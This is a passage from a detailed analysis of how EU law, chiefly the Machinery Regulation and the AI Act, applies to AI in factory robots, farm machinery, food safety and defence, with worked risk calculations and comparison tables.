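That date looks firm. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* shows only one change to it, a 2023 correction from 14 to 20 January. Manufacturers asked for more time to meet the requirements on protection against tampering and hacking, but in April 2026 the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A separate reform, in a text published by the Council of the EU, would make electronic declarations of conformity compulsory, possibly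 from the same day. CEMA's *Joint Press Release Machinery sector on Omnibus IV* (2026) objected that the proposal gave every affected industry except machinery two years to adapt.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The manufacturer assesses the machine's risks and reduces them in the same order as under Article 9 of the AI Act, with safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings. The manufacturer therefore cannot use a warning sticker in place of a guard it could have fitted.

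Several of the requirements in the Regulation's Annex III concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour", or matter especially for them:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its maker intended.
- The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning.
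- Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Safety software must be able to record data on its decisions, which stay available for one year. Records of the safety software versions installed stay available for five.
- The machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do in a way they understand.
- The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption.

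None of these requirements sets a minimum accuracy or mentions training data. If a company trains a person detector only on images of standing adults, it breaches the Regulation only if the machine is unsafe as a result, for instance because the detector misses a kneeling worker. An assessor has to think of that hazard without a data quality rule as a reminder.

### When a notified body must examine machine learning

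Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The exceptions are listed in the Regulation's own Annex I. A notified body must always assess products in Part A, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with a built-in safety system of this kind, though for those machines the body examines only that system. For products in Part B, such as devices that detect people, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

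It is unclear whether a neural network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. The recitals exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, which suggests that it falls outside Part A. But nobody programmed its behaviour line by line, and the recitals justify outside assessment on the grounds of opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to a fixed network.

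The wider reading, which includes networks that stop learning before sale, seems better. The Regulation already forbids learning that could make a machine dangerous, and a maker would struggle to prove that further learning can only improve a person detector. Most makers will therefore stop the network's learning before sale, so Part A would cover almost nothing on the narrower reading. The table shows how the effects of the two readings differ.

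| Person detector | Narrower reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Fixed, sold separately | Notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Notified body |
| Fixed, built into a robot by the robot's maker | Probably no notified body | Notified body |
| Already certified, then built into a robot | No new assessment just for building it in | No new assessment just for building it in |

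The third row also matters under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need third-party assessment. Industrial robots as such are not in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so on the narrower reading a fixed detector built into a robot would also fall outside the AI requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

An expert group with a subgroup on AI is drafting a non-binding guide to the Regulation. Until it is published, a robot maker would be wise to ask a notified body for an assessment. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer that already has a certificate under the old directive can get a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety, protection against tampering, or both, instead of starting again.

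### What the Digital Omnibus did to machinery

The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. They made two further changes.

The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents).

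The list omits Article 26, which covers deployers, so a factory that uses a robot will have no duties under the AI Act to oversee the robot's AI, though workplace safety law still applies. The list also omits Article 25(4), so when a robot maker builds on another company's model, the Act will not require that company to agree in writing to help the maker comply.

The other change concerns standards. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a system that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems", according to the text quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. This has little practical effect for now, because the only AI Act standard with legal effect for high-risk systems covers quality management, and the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific requirement of that kind until the delegated acts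 add one. IBF Solutions expects the Commission to request separate standards for machinery with AI.

No draft of the delegated acts appeared to be public by early December 2026. In August, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, said that the level of protection would depend on the acts' exact content. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend that to four. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the acts by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline, and manufacturers would need the text well before then to redesign their products.

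If the Commission is late, machinery will have no specific requirements for high-risk AI beyond those already in the Regulation. Medical devices do not have this problem, because the AI Act's requirements will apply to them directly.

The AI Act's exemption for models already on sale concerns the Act's own high-risk rules, and the Omnibus does not expressly extend it to new requirements in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a transition period, every robot a manufacturer sells after those acts start to apply will probably have to comply, even if the design is old.

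### What protects workers until August 2028

From 20 January 2027, workers will depend on the Machinery Regulation in its current form for just over 18 months. New machines must meet the requirements described above, and notified bodies will examine machine learning that performs safety functions, though it is disputed whether this includes fixed networks. Machines sold before 20 January 2027 stay under the old directive, which has no rules written for machine learning. EU workplace safety law also requires employers to assess the risks of the equipment they provide and keep it safe.

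During this period, no rule specifically requires a robot maker to check its training data for gaps, declare its detector's accuracy or report serious AI incidents under the AI Act. This results from the one-year postponement of the Act's rules for products, not from the move to Section B. Without that move, the rules would still not have started before August 2028.

Standards are a more immediate problem. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) recognised the 2025 editions of the main robot standards, EN ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots and EN ISO 10218-2 for the cells they work in. However, it recognised them under the old directive, and it repeals that directive's whole list of standards on 20 January 2027, less than five months after the decision was published. Robot makers need the Commission to recognise the standards again under the new Regulation.

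In April, the European Commission called its first such list a priority. CEN and CENELEC had nearly finished checking about 670 machinery standards against the new requirements, and the Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover a new topic such as AI safety. A robot maker should therefore read any restrictions on a standard as well as its title. EN 50742, a standard on protection against corruption, was due for publication in October 2026.

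### A robot that slows when a camera sees a person

Suppose a robot arm moves metal parts in an unfenced cell. A camera monitors the floor, and when a neural network detects a person, the robot slows enough to stop in time. People approach ten times an hour, and the network misses one approach in 10,000.

That gives 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 missed people an hour, or one every 1,000 hours. A factory that runs two shifts, about 4,000 hours a year, would have four misses a year in this one cell.

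Engineers usually rate safety controls under the standard ISO 13849, on performance levels from a to e. Level d, common for robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The camera's rate of 0.001 misses an hour is 1,000 times that limit.

The comparison is useful, but the two figures count different events. The ISO 13849 limit covers dangerous failures of the control system, such as a relay that sticks or a processor that freezes. The network can miss a person even when the camera delivers a sharp image and the processor works correctly, so the limit does not cover these misses. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a camera system whose hardware meets level d, even if the system overlooks someone every 1,000 hours. A buyer should ask for the miss rate separately, along with the clothing, postures and lighting used in the test.

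Not every missed person is injured, because the arm may be on the other side of the cell. If one miss in 100 leads to a collision, this cell would have a collision every 25 years, and a company with 50 such cells would have one every six months.

A better network would help, but the maker could hardly prove that it was good enough. To miss only one person per million hours, the network could miss only one approach in 10 million. By the calculation used earlier for driverless taxis, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a miss, or more than 340 years of continuous operation in one cell. Counting every video frame as a separate test would not solve this, because a network that cannot make out a worker in grey overalls against a grey floor in one frame will probably fail on the next frame too.

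### How designers deal with missed people

The usual solution is to give the safety function to a separate certified sensor, such as a safety laser scanner. The scanner measures reflected light and stops the robot if anything enters a set zone, whether or not it looks like a person. Test laboratories can check this with objects of a known size and darkness. The camera can still slow the robot early, which avoids many full stops.

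The scanner's zone has to be large enough to protect a person the camera fails to detect. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop from full speed, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres before the robot stops. From the slower speed, the robot might stop in 0.15 seconds, which reduces the distance to 0.4 metres. Real calculations also allow for outstretched arms and the robot's own movement.

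Using the 0.4-metre zone saves floor space but relies on the camera to slow the robot before anyone enters. If the camera misses someone, the robot is still at full speed when that person enters the zone, and it keeps moving for 0.35 seconds after the person could have reached it. The camera is then performing a safety function again, even if the documentation says otherwise. With the full 0.96-metre zone, the maker has a good argument that a camera fault endangers nobody and that the camera is not a safety component.

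A second camera adds much less protection than it appears to, because two cameras tend to miss the same people. Even if the second caught 99 of every 100 people the first missed, together they would still miss ten people per million hours instead of one. Designers can also fence off the robot, or limit its force and speed so that contact does not injure anyone. An emergency stop button cannot make up for the people the cameras miss, because EU law allows it only as a backup to other safeguards.

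Where no technology can fully meet a requirement, the Machinery Regulation accepts a design that comes as close as the state of the art permits. If a certified scanner would meet the requirement, a camera maker has a weak case for claiming this exception on the grounds that no neural network is perfect.

### Managing machines and managing workers

Much factory AI performs no safety function. Software that predicts when a bearing will wear out, or adjusts an oven to save energy, is normally subject only to the AI Act's general duties unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery law may still apply if the software is part of the machine. For example, the Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding a work rate set by the machine, so a manufacturer that builds in software to speed up a line must consider the people who work on it.

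The AI Act is much stricter about software that manages people. Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Moving machinery to Section B does not affect these uses. The high-risk rules apply to them directly from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms for employment systems generally.

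| Software | Not high-risk | High-risk under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Work scheduler | Sends jobs to whichever machine is free | Gives jobs to workers according to their past speed |
| Assembly camera | Checks that a part has all its screws | Scores each worker's mistakes |
| Forklift software | Finds the shortest clear route | Ranks drivers by braking and idle time |
| Assembly instructions | Shows everyone the same next step | Gives simpler work to people it judges to be slow |

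The same data can often serve the uses in both columns, so switching on a feature can turn a factory's system into a high-risk one. Before using a high-risk system, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. If the provider never intended the software for evaluating workers, the employer may itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

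The robot's camera could also be used to monitor workers. It records who enters the cell and how often, and a manager might want to use this in appraisals. Under the Machinery Regulation, records of safety software's decisions exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them. Using them to judge workers would be hard to defend legally, even without considering data protection law.

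### Humanoid robots

The robot standards developed around arms bolted to the floor, and one of their basic assumptions is that a stopped machine is safe. This assumption doesn't hold for humanoid robots, because an arm can brake and hold its position when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance. If a 60-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases as much energy as it would by running into someone at about 14 km/h.

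The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable and emergency stops to work without creating additional risks. It also allows a monitored stop that leaves the power on, and an emergency stop that triggers a protective movement, so a humanoid robot could kneel before it switches off. The designer still has to show that it can kneel safely on a wet floor while holding a heavy box, and after a leg motor fails. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

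A humanoid robot moves through the factory, so a fixed protective zone like the one calculated for a single arm no longer works. The zone has to move with the robot and change with its speed, posture and load. Keeping people out of that zone would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to work beside them, so makers will probably rely more on limiting the robot's force. That protects people from the robot's hand, but much less from a sharp part it is holding.

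### Robots run by general-purpose models

A conventional robot repeats a programmed task, and the company that installs it assesses the risks of that task. A robot run by a general-purpose model can take a spoken instruction for a task that nobody has assessed. It may also carry out the same instruction differently on different days, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how the next attempt will go.

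This is hard to fit into a law that defines machinery by its "specific application" and confines self-evolving machines to a defined task and movement space. A purpose such as "help in the warehouse" is too vague to assess. A manufacturer could instead define the permitted objects, areas, speeds and forces, and have a separate conventional controller stop any movement the model proposes outside those limits.

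A controller of this kind cannot detect a dangerous action that stays within its limits on speed, force and position. For example, the robot could pour a solvent into the wrong container or leave a heavy part on the edge of a shelf above a walkway. To prevent such mistakes, the manufacturer would have to restrict the robot to tested tasks and materials, which would remove part of the benefit of using a general-purpose model.

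Many of these robots run partly on remote servers. A lost connection must not create a hazard, so the robot needs enough control on board to reach a safe state alone. Updates are also a problem because the model's supplier may change how the robot behaves without changing the safety controller. The risk assessment must cover updates that the manufacturer foresees. If a factory makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan for, and the change creates a new hazard that requires new guards or certain other protective measures, the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

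The AI in humanoid robots may not be classified as high-risk. Humanoids are not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If a conventional controller performs all the safety functions, the manufacturer may be able to certify the robot without a notified body, and the model that moves the robot's arms would then not be high-risk, even though its mistakes could hurt someone. The delegated acts due in 2028 would not apply to that model, because they cover only high-risk AI.

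The Commission can close this gap by adding a category of robots to Annex I. It must first find that the category poses a serious inherent risk, taking into account accident data from at least the previous four years. Little such data exists for humanoids, but the Regulation also lets the Commission consider other information. It can place a category in Part A if existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. The Commission's current study of machinery accidents relies mainly on workplace accident statistics, so it is unlikely to provide enough evidence on its own to add humanoids.

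## AI in farming and food

Agri-food is one of the Commission's priority sectors, but most farm AI is subject only to the AI Act's general duties. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, Annex III doesn't mention farming or food safety, and Annex I includes no food law. Software that forecasts a harvest, recommends a fertiliser dose or sorts apples by colour is therefore not normally high-risk.

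The main exceptions are machines that could hurt someone. Three similar-looking products fall under three different laws.

| Machine | Main law | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless tractor | Agricultural vehicle regulation | Rules for working without a driver; AI requirements, with no deadline |
| Weeding robot | Machinery Regulation | AI requirements, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
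| Spraying drone | Aviation rules and pesticide law | Binding AI requirements; a general permission to spray |

### Getting a driverless tractor approved

*Regulation (EU) No 167/2013* defines a tractor as a farm or forestry vehicle with at least two axles and a design speed of at least 6 km/h, built mainly for its pulling power. Most new wheeled tractors need type-approval under this regulation before they can be sold.

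The EU regulation on tractor approval includes rules written for tractors with a driver, which are a poor fit for a tractor without a cab. They cover the driving seat, the noise the driver hears, protection if the tractor rolls over, and what the driver can see. The regulation's list of safety subjects includes reliable controls and emergency stops, but not detecting people. The company seeking approval also has a general duty to minimise the risk of injury to people nearby. An authority could therefore refuse a plainly dangerous tractor, but the regulation contains no test for deciding whether a driverless one is safe enough.

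Under Article 35, a tractor that uses new technology can be approved even if it cannot meet some of the existing rules. The company must explain which rules the tractor cannot meet and present test results showing that it is at least as safe as a tractor that meets them. The Commission must authorise the approval. Until it decides, the national authority can issue a provisional approval, valid only in its own country unless other countries accept it.

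Equivalent safety is easy to show for the roll-over frame, because nobody is inside the tractor. It is much harder to show for the driver's view, because the existing rules cover what a driver is able to see but don't cover how often drivers actually notice a child in tall maize. The company has to choose and defend its own baseline for human performance.

It could instead apply for national approval of a small series. The authority can then waive some rules if it sets alternative ones, but the number of tractors is limited each year. Other countries can be asked to recognise the approval, but may refuse if they have reasonable grounds to think the requirements are not equivalent to their own.

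Makers of tracked tractors can choose national rules instead of the EU regulation. The AI that detects people would probably still be high-risk under the Commission's reasoning about optional self-assessment. But AI requirements that the Commission adds to the regulation might never apply to a tractor approved under national rules.

### Kits, remote staff and liability

Some companies sell kits that make an existing tractor driverless. Mark (2026), in *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*, describes one from the manufacturer Agco that plans and carries out simple field tasks with little human input. Type-approval is for new vehicles, while the Machinery Regulation, as reproduced by Certifico, excludes equipment designed for tractors if it falls within the scope of tractor law. A kit fitted to a five-year-old tractor could therefore be covered by neither, so its maker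 should get a written view from the authorities before selling it.

John Deere's tractor kit uses 16 cameras. Wagner, in *Self-driving machines in agriculture*, reports that if the AI detects something that looks like a person, the tractor stops and live images go to a centre in the United States. The tractor may continue only after two employees independently agree. This is a strong safeguard against restarting too early, but it doesn't protect a person the AI fails to detect. Sending images of people on European farms abroad also raises data protection problems, and the system needs a good connection. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity, high prices and sceptical farmers among the main obstacles to adoption.

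John Deere gave no date for a German launch, citing unsettled liability as one reason. CEMA (2025), the association of European farm machinery makers, says the framework for liability and safety already exists but technical standards are missing. Both are partly right. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective driverless tractor can claim from its maker. But the directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, such as a neighbour's crop, or settle how the farmer and the maker share the blame if the farmer drew the field boundary in the wrong place.

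Approval does not settle whether autonomous tractors may drive on public roads either. A 2022 study for the Commission found it too early to set road requirements for them, according to CEMA's *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released*. For now, somebody has to drive the tractor between fields or transport it on another vehicle. TopAgrar's *W Chinach autonomiczne ciągniki pracują już na tysiącach hektarów* (2026) contrasts this with China, where autonomous tractors already work on thousands of hectares.

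### Getting a weeding robot approved

A robot that hoes sugar beet at 1 km/h is too slow to count as a tractor, so it falls under the Machinery Regulation. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the first EU law to cover "autonomous mobile machinery". From 20 January 2027, such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone surrounded by protective devices or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that create a risk. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to stop it remotely.

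The maker does not have to use AI for detection. The German company Digital Workbench relies partly on bumpers and a GPS boundary, according to Wagner. If none of the robot's safety functions use machine learning, it will probably not need a notified body. Its plant-recognition software would then not be high-risk.

Bumpers make sense at low speed because the machine has little kinetic energy. A one-tonne robot moving at 1 km/h has about 39 joules, while a 12-tonne tractor at 10 km/h has about 46,000. The tractor has to recognise a person from a distance because it can't safely rely on contact to detect them. Even on the slow robot, the bumper has to stop the machine before its wheels or hoes reach someone lying between the rows.

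A physical restraint may not be enough to make a farm machine safe. Wagner describes a prototype irrigation machine without extensive sensors, which cannot stray because it is always attached to its water pipe. It could still hit someone in the field, so a version sold after 20 January 2027 would need an enclosed zone or a way to detect people.

If the robot's safety system uses machine learning, a notified body must examine it, though it is disputed whether this applies to networks that stop learning before sale. CEMA (2024) wanted manufacturers to certify such systems themselves, based on a thorough risk assessment. This would save its members money, and they know their machines well. But manufacturers would be choosing their own tests while the standards are unfinished.

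The robot also needs a way to reach the next field. *Electromechanical Drawbar* (2025) describes a platform that lets a tractor carry a small robot on public roads, while heavier robots need a low-loader. A separate EU regulation from 2025 covers how self-propelled machines are approved for road use. In *European Type-Approval for self-propelled machines*, Schauer did not expect its detailed technical rules before 2026.

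### How to test whether a machine detects people

The main standard for autonomous farm machines, EN ISO 18497:2024, covers general design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. It addresses some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements, but Piovaccari and colleagues, who compared test protocols from France and Japan, found no internationally recognised certification process.

The French tests, called ARPA, begin with a standard obstacle that represents a seated person. The robot must raise an alarm and stop before touching it. A second test puts the obstacle in a chamber with artificial fog and rain, and a third checks whether the robot stays inside an irregular field with sharp corners. The last test uses a heated dummy of a child, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. The Japanese tractor test uses the same standard obstacle for people and objects,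 so passing it is weaker evidence that a tractor would detect a child lying in a crop.

Both may not adequately cover dust. John Deere told Wagner that dust from field work can block its cameras' view, and that radar would help but is still too expensive. A machine that passes tests in fog and rain may still fail in the dust behind a cultivator.

Passing the test is also little guide to how often a machine fails to detect people. Hipp and Hummel (2024), in *Rechtliche Grundlagen*, describe a German industry project that aims for a more useful result, the probability that a particular sensor and its software will detect a given object at a given distance in given conditions. An assessor could compare that figure with the machine's stopping distance.

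### Spraying drones

EU law bans spraying pesticides from aircraft, with individual exceptions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* (2025). A farmer who wants to spray pesticides with a drone therefore needs an exception from the ban as well as permission under aviation rules.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed letting member states grant a general exception for applying pesticides from certain types of drone, which the Commission would list. Under a text published by the Council of the EU, the pesticide would also need specific authorisation for use from drones. The Council kept this exception in its position of May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council agrees position to simplify and strengthen food and feed safety requirements*. In August, *Brussels gives drones a new mission* (Jochecová, 2026)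 described the exception as the least controversial part of the pesticide reform, though it was not yet law.

A drone that flies safely can still spray the wrong place. If its AI mistakes a hedge for a row of vines, pesticide can drift into a garden. Aviation authorities are used to judging the risk of a crash, but someone also has to test the spraying.

### When a sorting machine misses a toxin

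Aflatoxins are cancer-causing toxins made by mould. If one kernel in 5,000 in a batch of peanuts is contaminated, at 50,000 micrograms per kilogram, the batch averages 10 micrograms per kilogram. EU law allows up to 15 micrograms per kilogram in peanuts that still have to be sorted, but only 4 in those ready to eat.

The company's AI sorter normally removes 90% of the contaminated kernels, which brings the average down to 1. The next harvest is a different variety that shows the mould less clearly, so the sorter removes only half of them. The average is now 5, which makes the peanuts illegal to sell.

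A laboratory test may miss this. A 20-kilogram sample contains about 40,000 kernels, of which four are contaminated on average. Each contaminated kernel raises the sample's average by 1.25 micrograms per kilogram, so the sample exceeds the limit only if it contains at least four. If the contaminated kernels are spread randomly, about 43% of samples contain three or fewer. The company needs several samples, or better evidence that the sorter works on this variety.

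Food law makes the company responsible for getting that evidence. Under Regulation (EC) No 852/2004, food businesses other than primary producers must analyse the hazards in their process, control them at the critical points, and check that the controls work. A sorter that removes a toxin is one of these controls. The company could run kernels of known contamination through the sorter at the start of each shift and repeat the full test for every new variety.

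The company also has primary responsibility if the peanuts reach the shops. The general food law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, requires it to withdraw them, inform the authorities and, where necessary, recall what people have already bought. These duties apply even if the sorter caused the problem.

The sorter's maker has fewer public duties. Machinery law requires the machine to be hygienic and safe to work with, but sets no detection rate for toxins. The software protects people's health, so it arguably performs a safety function under the AI Act. But it would be high-risk only if the machine needed third-party assessment, and the Machinery Regulation's category for machine learning seems aimed at dangers from the machine itself. A consumer could in principle claim against both companies under product liability law, but could hardly prove that one bag of peanuts caused a cancer decades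 later. Who pays for the recall depends on the contract between the companies. A careful buyer would ask for a guaranteed detection rate for each variety and notice of every software update.

### Choosing whom to inspect and whom to pay

Food authorities can use AI to decide which businesses to inspect. The EU's Official Controls Regulation already requires them to inspect according to risk, taking account of a business's record. Annex III of the AI Act does not list this use as high-risk, but its entries on law enforcement may apply to an authority that investigates food fraud as a crime. Those entries cover some systems that assess whether a person is likely to offend.

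Software that targets inspections can miss violations at businesses that are rarely inspected. If inspectors rarely visit small bakeries, for example, they record few violations there, and software trained on those records will recommend even fewer visits. Keeping some inspections random lets the authority find the violations the software misses.

It is harder to tell whether Annex III covers AI used to check farm subsidy claims. Member states use satellite images to check whether farmers grew the crop or mowed the meadow they claimed for, and AI can do much of the comparison. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide on "essential public assistance benefits", including whether to reduce or reclaim them. Farm payments are probably outside this, because the Act's recitals give examples such as sickness, unemployment and housing support, and because many recipients of farm payments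 are companies. But one could reasonably argue that the payments are covered when a smallholder lives on them.

The classification matters because false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as in cancer screening. If 2% of a million fields are in breach of the rules, software that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant fields raises 18,000 correct alarms and 19,600 false ones. A paying agency should let farmers respond to an alarm, for example with a dated photograph of the field, before it cuts their payments.

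### Monitoring animals

The AI Act's biometric rules cover only people, so a camera that recognises individual cows by their faces is not a biometric system. Software that diagnoses lameness in cows is not a medical device, because EU device law covers only human patients. But the camera system becomes high-risk under the Act's employment entry if the farmer also uses it to evaluate how staff handle the animals.

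The definition of a safety component is broad enough to cover AI that controls the ventilation in a barn. If the AI fails on a hot day, thousands of chickens can die within hours. Chickens are property, and a component whose failure endangers property counts as a safety component. But the AI is still not high-risk, because a ventilation system does not normally need third-party assessment.

Older farming rules fill part of this gap. A 1998 EU directive requires farmers to carry out at least daily inspections of animals that depend on frequent human attention and of the automatic equipment essential to their health. It also requires an alarm and a backup system where animals depend on artificial ventilation. Milk hygiene rules let a machine check each cow's milk for abnormalities if it achieves similar results to a person. This simple but demanding test also works for AI, although the rules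 don't mention it.

### What field tests show

Manufacturers' own results need careful reading. Digital Workbench told Wagner that its machine could sow sugar beet for 20 hours without intervention from the operator beside it. By the calculation used for driverless taxis, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 interventions an hour, or about one every seven hours. Over a 200-hour season, that could mean up to 30 interventions. The result is encouraging for reliability, but the test did not measure yield and was far too short to assess the risk of rare injuries.

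A fair trial of a weeding robot's benefits would randomly assign strips of each field to the robot or the usual method. Soil and weeds vary so much within a field that the robot could otherwise look better simply because it worked the better half. The trial would measure surviving weeds, damaged crop plants, yield and hours of labour across several farms and seasons.

AgrifoodTEF, an EU-funded network of testing facilities, lets companies test AI and robots on farms, in food processing or in simulation. They can check, for example, how accurately a robot navigates or how well a camera tells weeds from crops. The results can also help farmers choose between products. A company that tests a crop-disease app there does so voluntarily.

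### The same mistake on many farms

There is a strong case for light rules for most of these tools. A farmer can compare advice with what is growing in the field, a bad recommendation usually causes financial loss rather than deaths, and a small company could not afford a medical-style assessment for an irrigation app.

That reasoning looks at one farm at a time. Suppose 1,000 potato growers each decide when to spray against blight, and each independently gets it badly wrong in 5% of years. About 50 lose their crop in a typical year, and a year with more than 80 losses would be very rare. If they all adopt an app that is wrong in only 2% of years, the average falls to 20 lost crops a year, but all 1,000 growers now lose their crops in the same year, perhaps after decades without any losses. The region's potato supply has become more fragile, even though each grower made a sensible choice.

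Food law allows contaminated products to be removed quickly once somebody finds the problem, but each company checks its own process, and five companies using the same sorting model may all miss the same toxin. The AI Act does little to address this risk because it classifies systems by their use, regardless of how many people rely on them.

Classifying every farm app as high-risk would be expensive. A narrower rule would require independent testing of AI that controls a serious food hazard, and some reporting of major errors once a tool advises a large share of growers. The reporting threshold would be hard to set, and setting it sensibly would require knowing how many farms use each model.

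## AI in defence

Article 2(3) excludes military AI from the whole AI Act, whereas most farm software falls outside only the high-risk rules, because neither high-risk annex lists it. The maker of a targeting system therefore does not have to prepare a risk file, declare an accuracy figure or affix a CE mark under the Act.

### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, puts into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both ministries and private companies. ECNL (2022), a civil society organisation, had complained that an earlier draft didn't make clear whether it covered systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armed forces. The final wording excludes these systems.

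The test is what the AI is used for, regardless of who the customer is. If a defence ministry uses AI to rank applicants for a civilian accounting job, that purpose is hard to call exclusively military, so the recruitment entry in Annex III probably applies.

The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusions in the same article mention both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps its duties as a model provider, even if some customers build weapons with it. It is less clear whether the same is true of a model made solely for one army. The Omnibus seems not to have changed this, since defence is not among the subjects listed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

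Recital 24 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, bases the exclusion of military and defence AI on the EU treaties. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. Defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty and is subject to public international law. The legislators considered that law the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force.

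Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the national security part of the AI Act's exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a state could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when it ordered telecoms companies to hand over data. But legislators may regulate less than the treaties allow, so the case law is stronger evidence that the treaties did not require such a wide exclusion than that the exclusion breaches EU law.

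### When a system changes sides

Recital 24 also explains what happens when a system moves between military and civilian use.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A military system serves a civilian, humanitarian or police purpose, even temporarily | Yes, to that use | The organisation using it for that purpose, unless the system already complies |
| A provider sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes | The provider and the civilian users, but not the armed forces |
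| An army uses a civilian system, modified or not | Not to the army's use | Nobody for that use; the provider's civilian duties remain |

In the first row, the organisation responsible for ensuring compliance is unlikely to have the evidence. Suppose the police borrow face recognition software from military intelligence to search for a suspect. The police would have to make sure that the software meets the high-risk requirements, but the documents that could show this may be classified. They would need to arrange access to the documents long before they needed the software.

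It is less clear whether the AI Act's military exclusion covers humanitarian work by soldiers. ECNL had asked whether the exclusion would extend to peacekeeping and other activities without lethal force. In the final text, it covers military purposes generally, but recital 24 lists humanitarian use as a reason for the Act to apply. If soldiers on a peacekeeping mission use AI to decide which families receive food first, the text could be read as either excluding or covering that use.

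### Three cases

An example is a targeting system that marks suspected rocket launchers in drone video and proposes them to an officer as targets. Only armed forces buy it, so it is outside the AI Act, whether the developer is a private company or a state arsenal.

If a company sells the same route-planning software to an army and a haulier, the AI Act applies because the software's purpose is not exclusively military. But the software is not high-risk, because route planning is not on the Annex III list, so the company has only the general duties.

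This changes if the software also assigns trips to drivers according to how they drove in the past. From 2 December 2027, the company then has to put the software through conformity assessment as a high-risk system, and the haulier has to inform its drivers and oversee the system. The Act does not require the army to do either, although the army gets a product tested for civilian use. The company could avoid the Act for its military sales by making a separate army version, but it would then have to maintain two products and still make the haulier's version comply.

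A border force might fly a drone whose AI detects people crossing a river and alerts a patrol. This AI is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control, except for checks of travel documents. Its provider can normally assess it without a notified body, and registers it in a non-public part of the EU database. National rules usually govern the flight software and decide whether the drone is safe to fly, because EU aviation law does not apply to aircraft on border-control missions for a state unless that state opts in.

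If the army flies the same drone along the same river only to detect armed incursions, the Act does not apply. If the drone is also used to report migrants to the border police, its purpose is no longer exclusively military. The government might reply that irregular crossings also threaten national security, and Verfassungsblog expects the line between national and public security to be difficult to draw. More intrusive systems could raise the same problem. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties, found that studies for EU institutions had considered using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, though it knew of no such use in practice.

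The drone's maker cannot control how a government describes its missions. Building the detector to the civilian requirements would be safest, because the maker could then sell it to both customers.

### Who checks military AI instead

| Check | Is it binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes, for every EU member state | The state itself |
| National procurement and certification | Yes, through national law and contracts | The defence ministry and military authorities |
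| NATO's principles for responsible AI | No, they are a political commitment | Each ally |
| European Defence Agency guidance | No | Nobody |
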